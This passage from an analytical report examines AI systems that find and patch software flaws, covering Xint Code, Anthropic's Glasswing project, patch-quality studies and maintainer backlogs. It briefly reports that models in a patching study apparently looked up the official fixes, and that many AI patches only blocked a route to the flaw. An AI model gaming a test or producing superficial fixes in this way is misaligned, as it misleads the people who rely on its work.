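| Together | 65 | 13 | 20% |

This rate would be very useful if it held up, but Xint chose the three examples, and the samples are small. If the 17 OpenSSL findings were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 43%. Leano also attributes the Ghostscript scan to the company's Mythos paper, which lists four other projects but not Ghostscript. Nobody outside the company seems to have published a false-positive rate for Xint Code.

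The OpenSSL scan flagged 411 possible flaws, and the researchers tested only 17 of them, or 4%. At Leano's pace, testing those 17 would take four to six hours, and testing all 411 would take 100 to 140 hours. RoboDuck's 20% cut involved the same problem, but here the scarce resource is people's time. Leano acknowledges that the rate may differ among the less severe findings.

The result then depends on rating severity correctly. Becker and Martin cite Anthropic's figures for Mythos, in which human reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports and came within one level in 98%. This is encouraging, but those reports had already passed an automated check, and Mythos is a different system.

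Leano argues against aiming for zero false positives, because keeping only the flaws that someone can reproduce would discard real ones, including flaws that are harmless in one configuration and dangerous in another. Six months later, Martin (2026), in *How Xint Code Reads a Large Codebase*, said that Xint Code has to reproduce anything an agent flags before reporting it to the customer. The product may have changed in between. If so, customers get fewer false alarms but probably miss some real flaws.

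### Losing track in long tasks

Martin also describes a test in which the company gave seven models a flaw to find. The models that failed kept returning to the same wrong ideas, whether they worked for five hours or 24. They used more than 96% of their tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, to re-read their own earlier work.

A successful agent might show much the same figure, because agents commonly re-read their whole history at each step. If every step adds the same amount of text, new material makes up only 2/(*n* + 1) of everything read after *n* steps, so the share of re-reading reaches 96% after 49 steps whether or not the agent is making progress. Martin gives no figure for the models that succeeded, so the repeated wrong ideas are better evidence of the problem than the percentage.

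Splitting the work among agents reduces the total amount of text they read. In the same simple model, one agent taking 100 steps reads 5,050 units of text, while ten agents taking ten steps each read 550 in total. Xint Code gives each small piece of a project to its own agent, along with information on how that piece connects to the code around it. RoboDuck did something similar in 2025, when its helper agents kept their searches and debugging out of the main agent's history.

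Pak described the same weakness in December 2026, when he spoke about models forgetting what they have done. 박 reports that Pak said performance falls sharply as a task gets longer if everything goes into the model's input at once. He wants the surrounding software to manage memory, run programs in isolation, call static-analysis tools and have the model build any tool it lacks.

That emphasis on the surrounding software fits Theori's experience with RoboDuck, whose supporting code caused so much trouble in the contest. Stronger models haven't removed the need for such code. Splitting up the work and managing memory are sensible remedies, but Martin doesn't say how many more flaws Xint Code finds this way than a single agent would.

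## How soon such systems can look after open-source software

The finalists had to release their code to collect their prize money, so all seven systems became open source soon after the August 2025 final. Carney told developers on DARPA's podcast that they now had "no excuse" not to use this kind of automation. DARPA said that maintainers were receiving reports of the real flaws the systems had found. It also added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that used their systems on critical software. Each finalist could earn up to $200,000 of this, in steps of $10,000.

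RoboDuck's code was not much use to a volunteer maintainer. Theori published it as an archive, with no support or bug fixes, and made it read-only in February 2026. Theori warns in its notes that the system is tuned for the contest's large model budget and can easily spend "$1,000 or more in under an hour". Users can switch to cheaper models, but they would have to fix any problems themselves. Trail of Bits, by contrast, also released a version of its system that runs on a laptop.

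To look after a project alone, a system would have to find flaws, write patches and apply them without anyone's approval. By December 2026, finding flaws was routine. Several tools also proposed patches, though many were wrong. Theori and Anthropic still wanted a person to review every patch before it was applied.

Pak doesn't seem to have given a date or forecast for when that might change. His closest remark came in June 2026, when he cited an analysis that more models as capable as Mythos were only months away. He was talking about the threat, not about how soon AI could maintain software.

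### What Theori found after the contest

Theori announced Xint Code in December 2025 and put it on general sale on 17 March 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Theori launches Xint Code AI platform to uncover hidden vulnerabilities* (2026), the product needs no harnesses, which people had to prepare for RoboDuck. By then it had found a severe flaw in the PostgreSQL database that had gone unnoticed for over two decades.

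In April, Xint Code found CVE-2026-6100, a flaw in CPython, the standard version of the Python language. (CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws.) In *Finding and Patching a CPython 0day in Hours* (Leano, 2026), the company says a researcher ran the tool on all of CPython for 30 minutes without telling it where to look. The researcher then passed the most severe finding to an AI coding assistant and crashed Python on the first attempt. A CPython developer received the report the next day and had a fix in place 31 minutes later. The Python project published the flaw the following Monday.

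Leano puts the total human work at under 45 minutes. But the developer also noticed that the mistake affected three decompression tools, while the report had mentioned only one. A patch that fixed only the tool in the report would have left the other two exposed. The catalogue entry, GCVE's *CVE-2026-6100*, credits Ryan Hileman, Stan Ulbrych and Seth Larson. It also notes that programs that decompress data in a single call were never at risk, so the flaw was narrower than Leano's word "critical" might suggest.

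At the end of April, Xint published Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that Xint Code had found. The flaw let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it, which Xint's researchers demonstrated on four major Linux distributions. The official fix came from the Linux project. In May, Xint presented another flaw, CVE-2026-31789, as a result of its work with DARPA to secure open-source infrastructure.

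Xint's most serious finds were in nginx, a widely used web server that F5 maintains. In September two Xint researchers, Soomin Shin and Joohyun Park, used their own AI tools to find a flaw that let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. Engineers turned their method into a general feature of Xint. To test it, Tim Becker ran Xint on 50,000 lines of nginx, and within 90 minutes it found four more flaws of the same kind.

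Leano (2026) says in *Disclosing an Internet Breaker* that this happened with "zero human guidance". That is a fair description of the 90 minutes, but Becker chose the code, and two skilled hackers had just worked out the method on the same program. The episode is better evidence than the contest results for Pak's point about combining expertise with AI.

Xint reported all five flaws on 16 October, and F5 released the fixes 34 days later:

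| Step | Who did it | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the reports and pass them on | HackerOne, which received the reports for F5 | 11 |
| Prepare the patches | nginx's developers | 14 |
| Check the patches | Xint's researchers | Less than 1 |
| Release the patches | F5 | 9 |

F5 also credited other researchers with finding two of the five flaws independently, and Leano accepts that one of them may have found a flaw first. If several honest teams were finding the same flaws, attackers may have been too, and five weeks is a long time to leave servers exposed.

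방 (2026), in *티오리 모의해킹 '진트', 미 DARPA ‘애플리케이션 보안 연구’ 수행*, reports that DARPA also became a customer, choosing Xint to examine in-house and open-source messaging apps used across the US Department of Defense. While preparing its bid, Theori used Xint to examine the Android version of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and in an hour found three flaws that could force the app to close. Signal's developers fixed all three in version 8.11.

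Discussing the contract, Pak said experts check the encryption in such apps closely but often neglect the code that handles the network or the operating system. 방 describes the work as analysis and risk assessment, so it will provide little evidence about automatic repair.

### Should a person approve every patch?

In August 2026 the company argued that no autonomous agent should publish changes to complex code without human review (Leano, 2026, *Xint's Auto-Remediation Approach*). A patch can leave the flaw in place, break the program, or add a new flaw while fixing the old one. Xint therefore proposes a patch but has no button for submitting it to a project. An engineer has to copy the patch in by hand, which is meant to make sure that someone reads it. Xint then repeats the original attack to check that it no longer works.

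In the contest, RoboDuck submitted 63 patches that nobody had read, but the organisers had supplied projects that built automatically, along with tests. Leano says that setting up a client's software so that an AI can build and test it would take manual work 90% of the time. Many projects also have tests that already fail, some only now and then, so an automated system can't easily tell whether a patch broke anything. RoboDuck lost a fraction of a point for a bad patch, but a bad patch to nginx could take down a lot of websites.

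Leano's main outside evidence comes from Off-by-1 Labs, the research team of the password-manager company 1Password. The team had two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, write 6,480 patches for six flaws, including Copy Fail. It excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the rest:

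| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw cleanly | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet made the test in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* deliberately hard by choosing flaws whose official fixes changed several parts of a program and including wrong information in some prompts. Even accurate guidance raised the share of clean fixes only to 31%, and wrong guidance cut it to 15%. The same two models also did most of the grading, and 1Password acknowledges criticism that its settings may have limited the patching tools. The results are good evidence about difficult flaws but much weaker evidence about ordinary ones.

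Leano reports that about 80% of Xint's patches worked in the company's own initial tests, which he says is better than the study's results. The comparison is weak because he doesn't say how many patches there were or how hard the flaws were.

Pak's figures also support the case for installing patches without an engineer's review. He says that the 20% of patches that failed had no effect, so none of them broke a program or added a flaw. Repeating the original attack would have caught every one. If that result held more widely, a system could safely install any patch that passed this test. 1Password's results suggest that it wouldn't hold for hard flaws, because more than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw only blocked the route to the dangerous code and left that code in place, where another input might reach it.

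The broader case for automation is that people can't keep up with a problem that DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, called "beyond human scale". In *AIxCC Part 1* (2026), a podcast episode from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, Carney said the next step was to bring the contest systems into open-source projects, to support maintainers and speed up automated patching. A maintainer could still have the final say.

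Skipping the final review might not save much time either. In the nginx case, Xint's researchers checked the patches the same day, and nearly all of the delay came from handling the reports, preparing the patches and releasing them. Automating the report handling and patch preparation could have saved up to 25 days. F5's developers may also have reviewed the patches during those weeks, so review probably took longer than the table shows.

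Anthropic, whose model was one of the two in the study, took a middle position in its reply to 1Password. It wants checks that run the patched program, and experts to do the final review "at current model capabilities", which implies that its advice may change. For now, Leano has the better argument on complicated flaws in important software, but his argument is weaker for simple flaws in well-tested projects, where nobody seems to have published a good comparison of patches with and without human review.

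### Can maintainers keep up?

Human review only works if someone has time to do it. The best public data comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck made the count and concluded that Glasswing was overwhelming maintainers.

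That count understates how many flaws have been fixed. On the same day, Anthropic (2026) listed 629 patched flaws on its disclosure dashboard. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the higher number includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), Garrity emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months, but the ledger also gained 4,613 entries in that time, well over half its total, and maintainers had had little time to deal with them.

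The dashboard's May figures, which Openwall (2026) preserved on a security mailing list, allow a fairer comparison:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

So maintainers were fixing a larger share of the flaws, but the backlog still tripled. Over those 164 days they received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that pace the November backlog would take nearly four years to clear, even if no more reports arrived.

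Leano says Xint often cuts the human work to less than 30 minutes per fix. If maintainers could match that, clearing the backlog would take about 2,200 hours, or a little over three hours for each of the 680 projects. The backlog's size suggests that most fixes take much longer, or that volunteers have even less time than that for each project.

Part of the extra work is sorting good reports from bad. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It therefore launched OSS Scanner, a free service for projects that sign up. Gooding (2026) writes in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* that the scanner's reports include proposed fixes. But by November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports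 had gone to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

The results at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were poor. VulnCheck says curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic, rejecting 19 (76%) and confirming six as low-severity flaws. Anthropic puts its rate of valid findings at 94.2%, but that figure covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as valid. The results at curl don't establish the quality of reports to other projects, but they do show why maintainers might dread receiving them. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be filed publicly, because so many were arriving from all sources.

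KIberblick runs a much smaller scanning service, which checks every finding before reporting it and includes proof in the report. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the self-reported figure fits the idea that checking findings carefully before reporting them gets more flaws fixed.

### Project Canopy

In 2026, Pak was concerned that this burden falls unevenly. He thought cheap AI attacks threatened every organisation, but according to 박, Pak said in September that only those able to build defences would have them. A bank can hire a company like Theori, but a school or volunteer project usually can't, even if the same flaws affect it.

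Project Canopy, launched in South Korea on 17 June 2026, is an attempt to help them. It aims to find flaws in software that the public depends on but that gets little spending on security, and to get those flaws fixed. 김 (2026) interviews Pak as the project's chair in *한국 보안 대연합 캐노피 "곧 글로벌기업도 합류"*. He is also a director of Project Plasma, the non-profit that runs it, and proposed the name Canopy. His role here is much more clearly documented than his role in RoboDuck.

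Pak said a non-profit runs Canopy so that no private company is at its centre. Theori's Korean company is nevertheless one of five "stewards", along with Dunamu, LG Uplus, POSCO DX and Hanwha General Insurance. The stewards supply money, staff or equipment and decide which software to examine first. They also decide whether to publish a flaw when the company responsible says it needs no patch. Other members get early access to Canopy's findings through a shared platform, which was still in preparation in June.

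By the launch, AI tools had found more than 8,000 flaws in software including Linux, major databases, school systems and the South Korean government's standard framework for online services. Pak said that some had patches but most still had to be reported, and that patching takes considerable time. He gave no false-positive rate, so the number of real flaws could be much lower.

Canopy does at least plan to help after flaws are found. Pak said it would sort flaws before reporting them, and could write patches, check patches written by others and advise on installing them. Maintainers lack this kind of help most, but it requires skilled people, and in June Canopy was still looking for them. One manager was due to join its office soon, and Pak hoped to add a dedicated team and outside hackers.
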